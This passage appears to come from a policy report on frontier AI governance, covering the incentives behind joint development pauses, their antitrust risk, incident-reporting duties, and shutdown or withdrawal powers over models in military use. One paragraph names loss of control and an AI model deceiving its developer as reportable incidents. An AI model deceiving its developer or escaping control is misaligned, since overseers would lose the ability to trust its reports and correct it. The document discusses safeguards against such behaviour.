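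Separate pauses are fragile, however. Suppose two developers each gain 3 points a month if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. In any single month, a developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Over six months, keeping a joint pause earns each developer 18 points. One that cheats and is caught after *d* months, at which point both start racing, earns

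4d + (6 − d) = 6 + 3d

so cheating pays only if it stays hidden for more than four months. Inspections that catch cheats sooner could hold a pause together even between rivals that don't trust each other. The pause should probably not have a fixed end date, because a developer with a few weeks left has little to lose by starting early. It could end when the developers meet agreed safety conditions instead.

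Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that would make a pause hold also increase the legal risk. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating are all evidence of an agreement to restrict output. Each developer could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test their models and order the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back its rivals' products. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

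The companies might obtain a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act within a month or so, but only if officials wanted one. Officials would have to consult Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chair, who has said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules, though he called this his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October the administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", or protecting themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

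The result therefore depends heavily on the president's view. With his support, the companies could have legal protection within months. Without it, they must choose between fragile separate pauses and the risk of triple damages. Even with his support, a six-month pause could be too long for American developers alone. If Chinese models are about 90 days behind, as one estimate puts it, their makers could catch up halfway through.

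### Which missing rules matter most

A duty to report danger in classified deployments would probably help most, because neither the Pentagon nor its overseers can act on a fault they don't know about. A House draft for the annual defence bill comes close to creating one. It would put a Pentagon official in charge of tracking AI incidents and give troops, staff and contractors a protected way to report them, even when the details are classified. The draft leaves unclear who would have to report, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*.

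Other proposals cover developers more generally. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give them seven days to report dangerous activity. The proposed FRONTIER Act would count stolen weights, loss of control and deception of the developer as incidents even if nobody was harmed, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Apollo Research (2025), which tests models for deception, suggested notifying the government within 24 hours. The main objection to such duties is that officials could use a report as evidence to restrict the developer, and that the collected reports would be a valuable target for spies. Congress could meet part of this objection by forbidding officials from punishing a developer for reporting in good faith.

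A right to withdraw a dangerous model from military use has less support, and no bill in Congress appears to include one. Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* would require developers to be able to cut off a model's users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. That requirement is hard to reconcile with NSPM-11's rule against vendor control. The main objection to a withdrawal right, which Michael raised against Anthropic, is that a vendor could end up with a veto in combat. A weaker right might be enough. The developer could formally ask for withdrawal, and a senior official would have to agree or accept responsibility in writing for continuing to use the model.

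A published standard for emergency orders would matter most when officials and a developer disagree about the danger. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) proposes that a developer first get a chance to fix the fault. If that failed, officials could restrict the dangerous behaviour or limit who has access, and order a global shutdown only for a credible risk of catastrophe. But officials may have only hours, and a developer could use each step to delay. An exception for imminent catastrophe would help, but the two sides would then argue over whether it applied. Any shutdown power could also suddenly deprive businesses of a model they depend on, as TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* notes.

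Felstead thinks the cleanest solution for joint pauses is a law requiring developers to stop at set danger thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He also thinks it is the least likely solution in the near term. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wants federal guidelines to protect cooperation on safety and cybersecurity. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, covers how antitrust law applies to sharing information about model risks. It might not protect a pause, because agreeing to stop goes much further than sharing a warning. Some lawyers think an antitrust waiver is less necessary than its supporters suggest. Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already leave considerable room for joint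 safety work.

Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before the new members take their seats (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, but Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if they did (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). The Pentagon could write a reporting duty into its next contracts without waiting for Congress or Trump.
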